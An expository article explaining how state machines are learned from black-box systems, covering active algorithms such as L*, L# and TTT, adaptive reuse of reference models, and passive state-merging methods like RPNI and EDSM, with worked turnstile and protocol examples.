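# Learned state machines as explanations of black-box systems

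## What does it mean to explain a black box with a state machine?

Automata learning is a family of methods that use a system's outward behaviour to infer a model that behaves the same way. The model is a state machine, a finite set of states joined by labelled transitions, which together determine what the system does next and which state it moves to. Engineers have long drawn such machines by hand when designing lifts, vending machines and communication protocols. In automata learning, the system already exists but nobody has a trustworthy drawing of it, so an algorithm produces one, either by feeding the system inputs and observing the responses or by analysing recordings of past behaviour.

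The system is a black box, meaning that an observer has access only to its inputs and outputs. A bank card, for example, keeps its program inside a sealed chip. Sometimes the code is available but of limited help. Fortz, Ghassemi and colleagues (2026), in *A research agenda for active automata learning*, describe old software that plays a crucial role but has no clear specification, and programs that are hard to analyse because parts of them come from libraries and outside suppliers. The owners of a neural network can print out every number inside it, but Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, observe that these numbers are often abstract and have no evident connection to the real world. Researchers therefore frequently treat neural networks as black boxes too.

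Before an algorithm can learn a state machine, someone has to decide what counts as an input or an output. The resulting finite set of symbols is the alphabet. For a vending machine, it might contain "coin", "button A" and "can drops". For a network server, it might contain a dozen types of message, without the addresses and timestamps that real messages carry. A trace is one recorded sequence of a system's behaviour, written in these symbols.

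### A stand-in for the whole system

A learned state machine is a surrogate, a simpler model that people study in place of the system it imitates. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, describe an explanation as an interface between people and a decision maker that has to be both an accurate proxy for the decision maker and comprehensible to people. They use "fidelity" to mean how accurately the proxy imitates the black box. Researchers can measure fidelity much like accuracy, for instance as a percentage of matching answers, but they compare the surrogate's outputs with the black box's outputs instead of the correct answers. A surrogate therefore loses fidelity when it gives the correct answer where the black box makes a mistake.

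An explanation can cover a whole system or a single decision. When a bank's model rejects a loan application, the applicant wants to know why that application failed, while an auditor wants to know how the model treats applications in general. Guidotti and colleagues call the applicant's kind of understanding local and the auditor's global. Burkart and Huber also distinguish fitting a surrogate, which can itself be local or global, from generating an explanation directly, for example by highlighting the features that mattered most to a single prediction.

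A learned state machine is normally a global surrogate. It predicts the black box's output for every sequence of inputs that the alphabet allows, including sequences nobody has tried. It also explains individual outputs, because a reader can follow the transitions from the start to any particular output.

Guidotti and colleagues list decision trees, rules and linear models as the models generally accepted to be interpretable. In their usual form, these take one set of features and return one answer, which suits a task like assessing a loan application. They are a poor fit for a system whose response to the same input depends on what came before, unless someone works out in advance which facts about the past matter and supplies them as features. In a state machine, the states represent those facts, and the learning algorithm's main task is to find the states.

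### Four kinds of state machine

The simplest kind of state machine is the finite automaton, which reads a sequence of symbols and either accepts or rejects it. It consists of an alphabet Σ, a finite set of states Q, an initial state q₀, a set F of accepting states, and a transition function δ: Q × Σ → Q that gives the next state for each state and symbol.

A Mealy machine has outputs on its transitions, so each output depends on the current state and the current input. It is named after George Mealy, whose *A Method for Synthesizing Sequential Circuits* (1955) dealt with the design of switching circuits. A Moore machine has outputs on its states, so each output depends only on the current state. In a Markov chain, each transition has a probability, and the probabilities of the transitions leaving each state add up to one.

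The choice between these models is partly a matter of convenience. Fortz and colleagues point out that a finite automaton amounts to a Mealy machine whose only outputs are 0 and 1, so learning methods carry over easily from one to the other. Moore and Mealy machines are also interchangeable, except for the first output, though the Moore version often needs more states. Markov chains are used for systems in which the same state can lead to different events and the frequencies of those events are of interest.

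### A turnstile with an extra state

A turnstile at a station entrance has two inputs, "coin" and "push". A coin produces no visible response. A push produces one of two outputs: the arm turns or stays blocked.

The designers intend the turnstile to work as a two-state Mealy machine that starts locked. When the turnstile is locked, the arm blocks a push and the state doesn't change, but a coin unlocks it. When it is unlocked, a push turns the arm and the turnstile locks again behind the passenger, while another coin has no effect.

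The device the factory delivers is slightly different. It stores up to two credits, so it has three states: no credit, one credit and two credits. Each coin adds a credit until there are two, and after that more coins have no effect. If there is at least one credit, a push turns the arm and uses up one credit. If there is none, the arm is blocked.

The shortest sequence of inputs that tells the two machines apart is coin, coin, push, push.

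| Input | Two-state design | Three-state device |
|---|---|---|
| coin | no response, now unlocked | no response, now one credit |
| coin | no response, still unlocked | no response, now two credits |
| push | arm turns, now locked | arm turns, now one credit |
| push | arm blocked, still locked | arm turns, now no credit |

No sequence shorter than coin, coin, push, push distinguishes the two machines. The device must first hold two credits, which takes two coins. The first push then turns the arm in both machines, and only the second gives a different result. The machines produce identical outputs on all eight sequences of three inputs, and this is the only one of the sixteen sequences of four inputs that separates them. An inspector who always tried one coin and then one push, as passengers do, could test the device for years without noticing the third state. If the two-state machine were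 an algorithm's current hypothesis about the device, this sequence would be a counterexample.

The two-state machine matches the designers' intent exactly but only approximates the device they got. How closely it does so depends on the measure. If fidelity is the share of input sequences on which the machine and the device agree from beginning to end, it is 100% for sequences of three inputs, 94% for sequences of four, and just under 50% for sequences of ten, where the outputs differ somewhere on 515 of the 1,024 possibilities. If the test sequences came from ordinary passengers, who seldom pay twice in a row, the figure could stay close to 100%. A fidelity score therefore means little unless the reader knows which inputs were tested.

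Whether two systems count as the same also depends on the alphabet, which determines what the observer can see. Suppose the design called for the turnstile to return an extra coin, and the alphabet had a symbol for a returned coin. Inserting two coins would then be enough to reveal the difference, without any pushing. *Standard Automata Theory and Process Algebra* (2022) quotes an early definition of an automaton as a black box that answers questions only with "yes" or "no", and discusses two machines that an experimenter cannot tell apart because those answers hide the difference between them.

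### States as classes of histories

To count a system's states without opening it, an observer can define each state by how the system would respond to future inputs. Two histories, meaning sequences of inputs the system might already have received, lead to different states if some further sequence of inputs would produce different outputs after one than after the other. If no further sequence of any length would do so, an observer could never tell the two histories apart from the system's later outputs, and the model can treat them as leading to the same state.

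On the real turnstile, the empty history (no inputs yet), "push" and "coin, push" belong to the same class because all three leave the device without credit. After "coin" and "coin, coin", the turnstile responds the same way to a first push but differently to a second. No later inputs can distinguish "coin, coin" from "coin, coin, coin", because the third coin has no effect. Every history, however long, falls into one of three classes, and these classes are the three states.

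John Myhill and Anil Nerode gave this idea its exact form in 1957. For a language L, meaning a set of symbol sequences, two histories u and v are equivalent if, for every continuation w, the sequence uw belongs to L exactly when vw does. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, some deterministic finite automaton accepts exactly the sequences in L if and only if there are finitely many equivalence classes. The smallest such automaton has one state for each class and is unique apart from the names of its states. This uniqueness is a considerable advantage in a surrogate, because two teams that correctly learn the smallest deterministic machine for the same system, with the same alphabet, will get the same machine whatever algorithms they used.

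Fortz and colleagues consider a property of this kind essential for any class of models that an algorithm is to learn by experiment. In *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages*, Fisman also notes that inference algorithms typically rely on the correspondence between states and classes of histories, and sees this as a common difficulty in extending them to more compact models and to infinite sequences.

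The theorem also shows that some systems have no exact finite machine. A turnstile that could store any number of credits would have infinitely many classes, because enough pushes will distinguish any two histories that leave different numbers of credits, such as seven and eight. Real counters have a maximum, but one that stops at 65,535 still gives a machine with 65,536 states, which is too many for a drawing to be much use.

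Under this definition, a single continuation with different outputs proves that two histories lead to different states, but proving that they lead to the same state would require trying infinitely many continuations. A learner that has never tried two coins followed by two pushes will put "coin" and "coin, coin" in the same class and arrive at the designers' two-state machine. Fortz and colleagues count completeness among the advantages of explanatory models learned from a running system. They argue that such models come from what engineers actually built and so cover all of its possible behaviours. This is a fair description of the goal, but a hypothesis is complete in this sense only if no counterexample remains undiscovered.

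The state machine does not depend on how the turnstile works inside. It would be the same whether the device kept its credits in a memory chip, in a pair of relays or on a ratchet with three notches. A more elaborate controller, with a clock and an error log, might pass through millions of internal configurations in a day, but the learned machine groups together configurations whose differences never affect the outputs in the alphabet. Saying that the turnstile is in the state "one credit" is a claim about how it will respond from now on, not evidence that some component inside it holds the number one.

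This limits what the state machine can explain. A station manager can use the three-state machine to predict what the turnstile will do and to work out what would have happened if a passenger had paid once instead of twice, but a mechanic can't use it to find out which part to replace. Writers on explainable systems, including Fortz and colleagues, speak of models that capture causal relationships between events and a system's reactions. In a learned state machine, the causes are inputs, and the causal claim is strongest when the learner chose those inputs itself, because each choice was then a small experiment.

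### From Moore's problem to working software

Edward Moore, for whom the Moore machine is named, asked in a 1956 paper on "Gedanken-experiments", or thought experiments, how an experimenter could identify an unknown sequential machine by supplying inputs and watching outputs. He gave a procedure whose number of steps grows exponentially with the size of the machine, and he proved that no procedure can avoid this in the worst case. For example, if every wrong attempt on a six-digit combination lock looks the same, an experimenter may have to try all million combinations to open it. In the same year, Lotfi Zadeh proposed the word "identification" for determining a black box's input–output behaviour by experiment, and control engineers still call this system identification.

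In *Language identification in the limit* (1967), E. Mark Gold asks what a learner can find out about an unknown language, given the class of languages it belongs to and a method of presenting information about it. The answer depends heavily on the method of presentation, and for some classes and methods Gold proves that identifying the language is impossible. His *Complexity of automaton identification from given data* (1978) studies how hard it is to identify a state machine from data that the learner cannot add to.

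*Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) introduced the algorithm behind most current work. The learner can ask how the system responds to any sequence it chooses, and it can propose a complete hypothesis and receive either a confirmation or a counterexample. With both kinds of query, the number needed grows only polynomially with the size of the machine. This is consistent with Moore's result, because in the lock example the counterexample in effect gives the learner the combination, so the teacher has to do the long search instead.

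At the end of the 1990s, Doron Peled and colleagues recognised that a real component could replace the teacher if the experimenter can reset it to its starting state. Running the component provides the responses, and a finite batch of tests replaces the teacher's confirmation. Fortz and colleagues list later studies of working systems, including TCP, which much internet traffic relies on for reliable delivery, TLS, which encrypts connections, Bluetooth, bank cards, biometric passports, the caching policies of processors, and the module that manages lane changes in an autonomous car. Industrial control software has been a particular target because it naturally takes inputs and produces outputs, and is often old. The Dutch company ASML, which builds chip-making machines, used automata learning to obtain models that featured in a 2019 challenge for software-analysis tools.

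## How is a state machine learned by questioning the system?

In Angluin's framework, a learner that starts out knowing only the alphabet asks a teacher two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner asks how the system responds to an input sequence, which for a finite automaton is either accept or reject. In an equivalence query, the learner asks whether a hypothesis is correct, and the teacher either confirms it or returns a counterexample.

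Researchers call a teacher that answers both membership and equivalence queries a minimally adequate teacher. The learner needs both kinds of query. Fortz and colleagues cite proofs that no algorithm can learn finite automata in polynomial time from membership queries alone or from equivalence queries alone. On a real system, a batch of tests replaces the equivalence query, so a "yes" means only that no test found a difference between the learned model and the system.

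### The observation table

L* (pronounced "L star"), the algorithm that Angluin published with the framework, records the system's answers in an observation table. Each row represents a history and each column a continuation. Each cell holds the system's answer to its row's history followed by its column's continuation. *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (Pan, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which adapts L* to robot control, describes the columns as tests for telling histories apart.

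The upper rows are the histories that currently represent states. The lower rows extend these histories by one input and show where the transitions lead. Learning begins with one upper row and one column, both for the empty sequence ε.

Before proposing a hypothesis, the learner checks two properties:

- The table is closed if every lower row has the same entries as some upper row. If a lower row has entries found nowhere above, its history leads to a state that has no representative yet, so the learner moves that row to the upper group.
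- The table is consistent if any two upper rows with the same entries still match after each possible next input. If some input a leads to rows that differ in column u, the two histories were in different states all along. The learner then adds the column au, meaning a followed by u, which shows the difference directly.

Each repair creates empty cells, and the learner fills them with membership queries.

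A closed and consistent table can be translated into a finite automaton. Each distinct pattern of entries among the upper rows becomes a state. The pattern of row ε is the initial state, and a state is accepting if its pattern has a 1 in column ε. Input a leads from the state of history w to the state whose pattern matches row wa. This next state exists because the table is closed, and it is the same for every history that shares w's pattern because the table is consistent.

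The learner applies the Myhill–Nerode idea with a finite list of continuations instead of all possible ones, so two rows may match only because the continuation that would separate them is not yet a column. The hypothesis can therefore have too few states but never too many, and each counterexample makes the learner add at least one state. For a system with n states, the learner can propose at most n − 1 incorrect hypotheses.

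### A worked example

Fortz and colleagues apply L* to a small communication protocol in which b opens the connection and a sends a message. A legal sequence is one b followed by any number of a's, so the system accepts b, ba and baaa but rejects ab, bb and the empty sequence ε.

The first table has the upper row ε and the lower rows a and b. The system accepts b and rejects ε and a. The table is not closed, because the row for b contains a 1 and the only upper row contains a 0. The learner therefore moves b to the upper group and adds two new lower rows, ba and bb.

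| History | Group | ε |
|---|---|---|
| ε | upper | 0 |
| b | upper | 1 |
| a | lower | 0 |
| ba | lower | 1 |
| bb | lower | 0 |

This table is closed and consistent, so the learner proposes a hypothesis with two states. In the initial, rejecting state, an a changes nothing and a b leads to the accepting state. In the accepting state, an a changes nothing and a b leads back to the initial state. Among sequences of up to two inputs, the hypothesis is wrong only about ab, which it accepts because the leading a has no effect. The teacher returns ab as a counterexample.

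L* adds a counterexample and all its prefixes to the upper rows, in this case ab and a. The histories ε and a now have the same entry, 0, but appending b gives a legal sequence after ε and an illegal one after a, so the table is inconsistent. The two extended rows differ in column ε, so the learner adds the column b.

| History | Group | ε | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | upper | 0 | 1 |
| b | upper | 1 | 0 |
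| a | upper | 0 | 0 |
| ab | upper | 0 | 0 |
| ba | lower | 1 | 0 |
| bb | lower | 0 | 0 |
| aa | lower | 0 | 0 |
| aba | lower | 0 | 0 |
| abb | lower | 0 | 0 |

The upper rows now show three patterns, which become three states. From the initial state (0, 1), b leads to the accepting state (1, 0), where further a's change nothing. An initial a or a second b leads to (0, 0), which the system never leaves. This state represents a session that has already broken the rules. The teacher confirms the hypothesis.

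The run takes two equivalence queries and 14 different membership queries, because four of the table's 18 cells repeat sequences that the learner has already tried. The table also has two upper rows, a and ab, for the same state. The learner has to fill in the extensions of both, which is wasteful but hardly matters in an example this small.

### Learning outputs instead of yes or no

L* needs little change to learn Mealy machines. *Active Learning of Symbolic Mealy Automata* (Irie, Waga and Suenaga, 2025) credits the extension to Oliver Niese. Each cell holds the system's output at the end of the sequence, and the table has a column for each individual input. Each row lists the system's next output for every input, so the learner can read the hypothesis's outputs from it. Many authors call the queries "output queries" in this setting, but they work like membership queries.

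For the turnstile that stores up to two credits, the table starts with the columns "coin" and "push". A push at the start doesn't turn the arm, but a push after one coin does, so "coin" becomes an upper row. Each remaining row matches one of these two, so the first hypothesis is identical to the designers' two-state machine. The ten sequences tested so far contain at most three inputs each, which is too few to distinguish the device from the design.

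Once the teacher returns the counterexample "coin, coin, push, push", the table becomes inconsistent because the rows for "coin" and "coin, coin" match, but the rows for "coin, push" and "coin, coin, push" do not. The learner adds the column "push, push", and "coin" and "coin, coin" become separate states.

### Cutting down the number of queries

In L*, a counterexample of length m can add m upper rows. With k inputs, n states and up to n columns, the number of cells grows in proportion to kmn² in the worst case. The factor m is the main problem, because counterexamples often come from random tests or from monitoring a system in use and can be very long.

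Ron Rivest and Robert Schapire found a way to extract the useful part of a counterexample by binary search. The learner replaces the beginning of the counterexample with the short sequence that leads to the same state in the hypothesis, then submits the result to the system. The system's answer contradicts the hypothesis when nothing is replaced and agrees with it when everything is replaced. Somewhere in between, replacing one more input changes the result from contradiction to agreement, which shows where the hypothesis has merged two different states. For a counterexample of 1,000 inputs, the search takes about ten queries. In the protocol example, a and ε lead to the same state in the hypothesis. Replacing the a in ab with ε leaves b, which the system accepts although it rejects ab. So a and ε lead to different states in the system, and b is the continuation that separates them. Adding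 only the column for b to the earlier table leads to the same three-state machine with 11 different membership queries instead of 14.

Michael Kearns and Umesh Vazirani replaced the table with a discrimination tree, a decision tree for recognising states. For the protocol, the first test is whether the system accepts the history as it stands. If so, the history leads to the accepting state, and no further test is needed. If not, the second test adds a b, which separates the initial state from the state for broken sessions. After each history, the learner runs only the continuations on one path through the tree, rather than all of them.

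The trees can still fill up with overly long tests. *The TTT Algorithm* (Isberner, Howar and Steffen, 2014) illustrates this with a file that a program can open, read and close, but can write to only after the access mode changes. The change has no visible effect until the program opens the file and writes to it. Suppose a hypothesis does not distinguish between the access modes, and monitoring records 15 operations ending in a successful write. Only three of them matter: changing the mode, opening the file and writing to it. Earlier algorithms store long stretches of the irrelevant operations and run them again in later queries.

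TTT, named after its three tree-shaped data structures, treats a continuation taken from a counterexample as temporary. It builds permanent ones by putting a single input in front of a continuation it already has. For example, "write" separates an open, writable file from an open, read-only one, so "open, write" can separate the corresponding closed files. After TTT processes the long counterexample, its data structures are the same as if the counterexample had contained only the three relevant operations.

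### Searching for differences with L#

*A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness* (Vaandrager, Garhewal and colleagues, 2021) introduced L# (pronounced "L sharp"), a learning algorithm that stores its observations in a tree. Each path from the root records an input sequence the learner has tried and the system's outputs. Two nodes are apart if the learner has run some input sequence from both and seen different outputs. If the system's answers are repeatable, no later observation can overturn this evidence.

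The learner maintains a set of nodes, called the basis, that are all apart from each other. They are the states that it has definitely found. The nodes one step beyond the basis form the frontier. Four rules drive the algorithm:

1. If a frontier node is apart from every basis node, it is a new state and joins the basis.
2. If the learner has not yet tried some input from a basis node, it tries it.
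3. If a frontier node could still be the same state as either of two basis nodes, the learner runs the sequence that separates those two. Whatever the output, it rules out at least one of them.
4. If every basis node has a transition for each input and no frontier node is a new state, the learner connects each frontier node to a basis node that it could match and submits the resulting hypothesis.

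In the turnstile example, the counterexample distinguishes the node "coin, coin" from both basis nodes, so that node becomes the third state. L* learns the same machine, but it looks for rows that agree, while L# uses only evidence that nodes differ.

In the worst case, L# needs on the order of kn² + n log m membership queries. The machine has kn transitions, and finding where each one leads can take up to n queries. There are at most n − 1 counterexamples, and each requires about log m more queries. Vaandrager and colleagues note that this equals the best known bound, which Rivest and Schapire's method and TTT also achieve, so the differences between these algorithms show up only in practice. On models of bank cards and of the SSH, TCP and TLS protocols, with up to 66 states, L# needed between one and four queries per transition on average.

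The basic version of L# did no better than TTT in these experiments. A second version chooses each input based on the previous output, which can identify a state in one query where fixed sequences would need two or more. This version was among the fastest on every model. But when Vaandrager and colleagues also counted the tests that replaced the equivalence queries, the totals for all the algorithms they compared were close, probably because the tests made up most of each total. Storing every observation in a tree can also limit the size of the models L# can learn. The prototype handled hundreds of states easily but failed on an industrial model with 3,410 states and 78 inputs, for which the tree would have needed about 25 million nodes.

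### LearnLib and AALpy

Few users have to program these algorithms themselves. LearnLib, an open-source Java library from TU Dortmund, and AALpy, a Python library, both include L*, Kearns and Vazirani's algorithm, and L#. According to the April 2025 comparison by Fortz and colleagues, LearnLib also has TTT and can learn programs whose procedures call each other, while AALpy can learn Markov chains and other probabilistic models.

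Many other tools have disappeared. In *LearnLib*, Frohme, Howar and Steffen (2025) list several whose development stopped when their developers moved on. Besides LearnLib, AALpy is the only actively maintained tool they know of. A LearnLib user has to supply the alphabet and a connection to the system, and can assemble the rest from ready-made parts.

### What the system has to allow

Isberner and colleagues name four conditions for active learning. The experimenter must know which operations the system offers, be able to observe its reactions, and be able to reset it. The system must also behave deterministically, at least at the level of the chosen output symbols. These conditions are demanding, but Isberner and colleagues point out that other researchers have learned the protocols of botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, without the operators' cooperation.

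The reset matters because each membership query describes a sequence from the initial state. If the previous query affects the outputs of the next one, the learner will attribute the effect to the wrong input sequence. For some systems, a reset takes far longer than the query itself, and for others it's impossible. Some algorithms then use a homing sequence, a series of inputs whose outputs reveal which state the system has ended up in. On the turnstile, two pushes are enough, because they use up any credits. But the learner needs such a sequence before it has learned the machine. Vaandrager and colleagues describe one reset-free algorithm that is competitive with a descendant of L* on standard benchmarks, but whose performance varies hugely between models of similar size and structure. Fortz and colleagues caution that all these reset-free algorithms depend on further assumptions.

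A more insidious problem arises when the same query gets different answers. If a network loses a packet, the learner records no reply where the system would normally have given one. The standard algorithms treat the missing reply as proof of a new state, and because they never discard evidence, one lost packet can distort everything they learn afterwards. The usual remedy is to repeat each query and take the majority answer. Researchers learning a model of Bluetooth Low Energy, a low-power form of Bluetooth, repeated queries and discarded outliers, according to Fortz and colleagues, who warn that such repetition severely limits the size of system that can be learned. Another option is to learn a non-deterministic or probabilistic model, which includes the noise as part of the behaviour. Fortz and colleagues see no consensus on the best approach.

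The system's speed matters because learning can require so many inputs. *State Matching and Multiple References in Adaptive Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2024) mentions that a leading algorithm may send several million inputs to learn a machine with 31 states and 22 inputs. Here kn² is only about 21,000, but each query contains many inputs, and the tests add more. Three million inputs take 50 minutes at a millisecond each, but almost five weeks at a second each. The system's response time is typically one of the bottlenecks, so LearnLib can cache answers to avoid repeating queries, and can spread queries over several copies of the system. Caching helps with any system, but a program is easier to copy than a physical device such as a car key.

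### Reusing the model of an earlier version

A new version of a program usually behaves much like the old one, so learning its state machine from scratch means rediscovering much of what its owners already know. Adaptive learning starts from a reference model, such as the state machine of the previous version or of another product that follows the same standard.

The reference model supplies sequences that may reach new states and sequences that may tell states apart. Earlier methods combined them in a fixed way, so a small change near the start of a program could make the whole reference useless. For example, if the new version requires a login first, none of the old sequences reaches the state it used to reach. Kruger and colleagues addressed this with an extension of L# called AL#. It compares the outputs observed from each newly found state with those of every state in the reference.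 When a new state behaves like a reference state, AL# tries the reference's separating sequences from the new state, however the system reached it. The match can be inexact, because AL# picks the reference state that agrees with the new one on the most inputs.

A poor reference can waste queries, but it can't make the result wrong as long as the equivalence queries are reliable. Every state in the new model is still based on differences in the real system's outputs. *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (2026) describes a related method that uses a less detailed reference and compares only whether input sequences lead to an error.

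To measure the savings, Kruger and colleagues altered six protocol models in 14 ways and learned each altered version with the original as the reference. For one kind of change, L# needed 101.7 million inputs in total and AL# needed 1.2 million. For another, the saving was smaller, from 100.1 million to 68.1 million. When the altered system joined a scrambled copy of the original to the original itself, AL# mistakenly matched scrambled states to original ones and needed 141.1 million inputs. That was less than half of what L# needed, but a variant that required exact matches needed only 36.8 million.

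*Incremental Fingerprinting in an Open World* (Kruger, Johnsen and colleagues, 2026) uses adaptive learning to identify the software on a device from its behaviour, for instance to check for a known vulnerability. Existing methods compare the device with a library of models and assume that the library is complete. In an experiment with 596 TLS implementations that share 22 state machines, removing one machine from the library caused 4.5% of the implementations to be misidentified. With half the machines missing, 45.9% of the matches were wrong.

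INFERNAL first looks for the device's most likely match in the library of models, then tests the device against it. If the tests find a difference, AL# learns a new model using the whole library as reference, and the new model is added to the library. Starting with models of 11 of the 22 machines, INFERNAL needed 3.5 million interactions and misidentified 0.7% of the implementations. Learning every implementation from scratch took 14.2 million interactions and got 32.9% wrong, because the tests often missed states.

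Much of the saving came from skipping learning, since only about a quarter of the TLS implementations required a new model. When L# replaced AL#, learning took about 26% more effort on average across the benchmarks. The effect of reuse on accuracy may be more important. Kruger and colleagues suggest that AL# produces more complete models because it checks whether states known from other implementations also exist in the new one. But a library can also spread errors, because a model learned with too few tests becomes a candidate match for every later device. For one set of Bluetooth models, more thorough testing during learning reduced later misidentifications, although the TLS results showed no clear trend.

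## How is a state machine learned from recordings alone?

Active learning works only if the learner can query and reset the system. It is impractical to restart a power station a hundred thousand times to learn a model, and a burnt-out device can't be queried, though its log may survive. Even a system that accepts queries can be hard to connect to a learner. *Active vs. Passive* (2022), a comparison of learning methods for network protocols, warns that the work of setting up an interface can make active learning impractical, and reports that interaction with the devices was the bottleneck in learning Bluetooth Low Energy.

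Passive learning builds a state machine from existing traces. Researchers have used it on recordings from a security product, an autopilot and agents built on language models. The learner cannot control what the recordings contain, so it has to infer from them which histories lead to the same state. Most methods do this by building a tree and then merging its states.

### From a prefix tree to a state machine

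In a prefix tree, the root represents the empty history, and each trace is a path from the root. Two traces share a path until they first differ, where the path branches. The tree therefore has one state for every distinct prefix of the traces. It is already a state machine, but it reproduces only the recorded traces.

The algorithm merges pairs of states to get a more useful model. The merged state takes over the transitions of both. If both had a transition for the same input and output, the merged state would have two possible next states, so the algorithm merges those too, and continues down the tree until the conflict is gone. Von Berg and Aichernig (2025) call these implied merges in *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning*. If an implied merge would join an accepting state to a rejecting one, or give a deterministic model two different outputs for the same input, the algorithm abandons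 the original merge.

A passive learner can compare two histories only on the continuations in the recordings, whereas L* can run new ones. If two states share few recorded continuations, they may look compatible only because there is little to compare.

*Interpreting Finite Automata for Sequential Data* (Hammerschmidt, Verwer and colleagues, 2016) explains why merging generalises. A tree has no cycles, so it accepts only a finite number of sequences. Merging a state with one of its descendants creates a loop, and a machine with a usable loop accepts infinitely many sequences. A merge can add sequences to those the machine accepts but never remove any, so a bad merge makes the model too permissive.

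### RPNI on seven strings

The best-known merging algorithm is RPNI, short for "regular positive and negative inference", which José Oncina and Pedro García published in 1992. It builds the tree from accepted strings only and uses the rejected strings to check merges. It tries to merge each state with the states already kept, starting with the shortest histories, and adopts a merge if the resulting machine still rejects all the rejected strings.

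In the small protocol from the L* example, b opens a connection and a sends a message. Suppose the recordings contain the accepted strings b, ba and baa and the rejected strings ε, a, ab and bb. The tree is a chain of four states, one for each of the histories ε, b, ba and baa, and the last three are accepting. The machine rejects any string that requires a missing transition.

| Attempted merge | Effect | Result |
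|---|---|---|
| b with ε | The machine accepts ε, which the system rejects | abandoned |
| ba with ε | The machine accepts ε, which the system rejects | abandoned |
| ba with b | The machine accepts b followed by any number of a's | kept |

After the successful merge, the a-transition that led from b to ba leads from the merged state back to itself. The state ba also had an a-transition to baa, so baa must join the merged state too, which leaves two states. The machine rejects a and ab at their first symbol and bb at its second, and it accepts baaa, which is not in the recordings. Adding a third state to catch the missing transitions gives the same machine that L* learned.

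*Review of Automaton Learning Algorithms with Polynomial Complexity* (Haneef, 2024) works through an example with a less obvious pattern, strings with an odd number of *a*'s. From the accepted strings *a*, *ab*, *bab* and *abaa*, RPNI builds a tree with eight states. It cannot merge the root with the state reached by reading *a*, because the machine would then accept the rejected string *baa*. Six other merges succeed and leave two states, one for an even number of *a*'s and one for an odd number. RPNI can also be a component of more powerful learners. *Scalable Learning of One-Counter Automata via State-Merging Algorithms* (2025) uses it to learn machines with an added counter, which could describe a turnstile with unlimited credits.

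Without the rejected strings, nothing in the protocol example prevents the learner from merging b with ε, which puts a b-loop on an accepting initial state. Merging ba with that state adds an a-loop and absorbs baa. The result is a single state that accepts every sequence of a's and b's. This machine agrees with all three recordings, but it also accepts abb and other sequences that break the protocol.

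### Why accepted strings are not enough

Gold proved in 1967 that no algorithm can avoid the underlying problem, though a more careful one might avoid this particular mistake. In his framework, a learner receives one string after another and guesses a language after each. It identifies the language in the limit if it eventually settles on a correct guess and never changes it, even if it doesn't know that it has succeeded. No learner can identify all the regular languages, which are the languages that finite automata accept, from accepted strings alone, even if every accepted string eventually appears. *Language Generation in the Limit*, a 2024 paper that revisits the framework, notes that Angluin later characterised exactly which families of languages a learner can identify in this way, and that these families are very limited.

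The protocol shows why. Suppose a learner can identify any finite set of strings. Someone shows it b repeatedly until it guesses the language that contains only b, which it must eventually do because that language is finite. They then show it ba repeatedly until it guesses the language containing b and ba, then baa, and so on. Every string made of a b followed by any number of a's eventually appears, so the sequence is a fair presentation of the protocol. But the learner changes its guess infinitely often and never settles on the protocol's language.

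Rejected strings remove the obstacle. A learner could list all finite automata from the smallest upwards and always guess the first one that agrees with the data. Every wrong automaton earlier in the list than the right one differs from the system on some string, and that string will eventually appear in the data and rule it out. But this search can take a lot of computation. Gold's 1978 paper showed that finding the smallest automaton consistent with given data is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases. RPNI runs in polynomial time because it never reconsiders a merge, but it isn't guaranteed to find the smallest automaton.

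How much data RPNI needs depends on the system. A characteristic sample for a language and learning algorithm is a set of labelled strings from which the algorithm produces a correct automaton, even when other correctly labelled strings are added. *Passive Learning of Symbolic Automata over Monotonic Algebras* (2026) calls a class of automata efficiently identified if the size of such samples is polynomial in the size of the smallest automaton, and if computing the samples and learning from them both take polynomial time. Finite automata meet this standard.

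Three of the seven strings, b, ba and ε, form a characteristic sample for RPNI and the protocol. The system accepts b and ba and rejects ε. Rejecting ε rules out both wrong merges, and ba supplies the transition that becomes the loop. Additional accepted strings only lengthen the chain that folds into the loop, and additional rejected strings can't contradict a correct machine.

Working this out required already knowing the protocol. An analyst who has a million log entries but no model can't tell whether they include a characteristic sample, so the theorem is little reassurance about any particular log.

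### Merging where the evidence is strongest

RPNI takes the first merge that causes no contradiction, even if the training data contain little that could contradict it. Lang, Pearlmutter and Price (1998), in *Results of the Abbadingo One DFA Learning Competition*, point out that wrong merges compound, because each one imposes false constraints on later merges. In the competition, participants received strings labelled by a hidden, randomly generated automaton and had to predict its labels for 1,800 new strings with at least 99% accuracy. The automata had roughly 64 to 512 states.

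Price was one of the two winners. His method, evidence-driven state merging (EDSM), puts accepted and rejected strings into the same tree, where some states have no label. A merge scores one point each time it compares two labels that match. Comparisons with an unlabelled state score nothing, and a single mismatch rules the merge out. The algorithm then carries out the highest-scoring merge.

With the seven protocol strings, merging ba with b scores two points because it combines the accepting labels of b, ba and baa. Merging ab with a scores one point, since both are rejected. Merging ab with the root also scores one point, but it is a mistake because the model would then accept abb. The data support these last two merges equally, but EDSM at least makes the two-point merge first. A recording in which the system rejects abb would rule out the merge with the root.

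Price also estimated how high a score is high enough. Suppose that learning takes m merges, that each merge survives t independent label checks, and that a check exposes a wrong merge with probability p. The probability that all the merges are right is then

d = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^m.

A 64-state automaton with two symbols takes at most 65 merges. If each check has an even chance of exposing a mistake, ten checks per merge make d about 0.94. For the competition's 64-state problems, the best opening merges scored 19, 13 and 5 points at the three levels of data density. Plain EDSM could solve the first two problems but not the third. The other winner, Hugues Juillé, solved that one by adding a search over the early merges. Nobody solved the three larger problems at the lowest density.

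In a later test on 1,000 problems, each with a random automaton of about 64 states and 2,000 random training strings, EDSM reached 99% accuracy on 379. An older algorithm that merges states in a fixed order did so on 26. Lang and colleagues acknowledge, however, that an adversary could construct problems that defeat EDSM.

Comparing every pair of states is slow, so most implementations colour the states to limit which pairs they compare. Red states are the ones the algorithm has decided are different from one another, and the root starts red. States one step beyond the red states are blue. If a blue state can't merge with any red state, it becomes red. Otherwise, the algorithm performs the best merge between a red state and a blue one. The red and blue states resemble the basis and frontier of L#, except that a passive learner can't run another test when a blue state fits several red ones.

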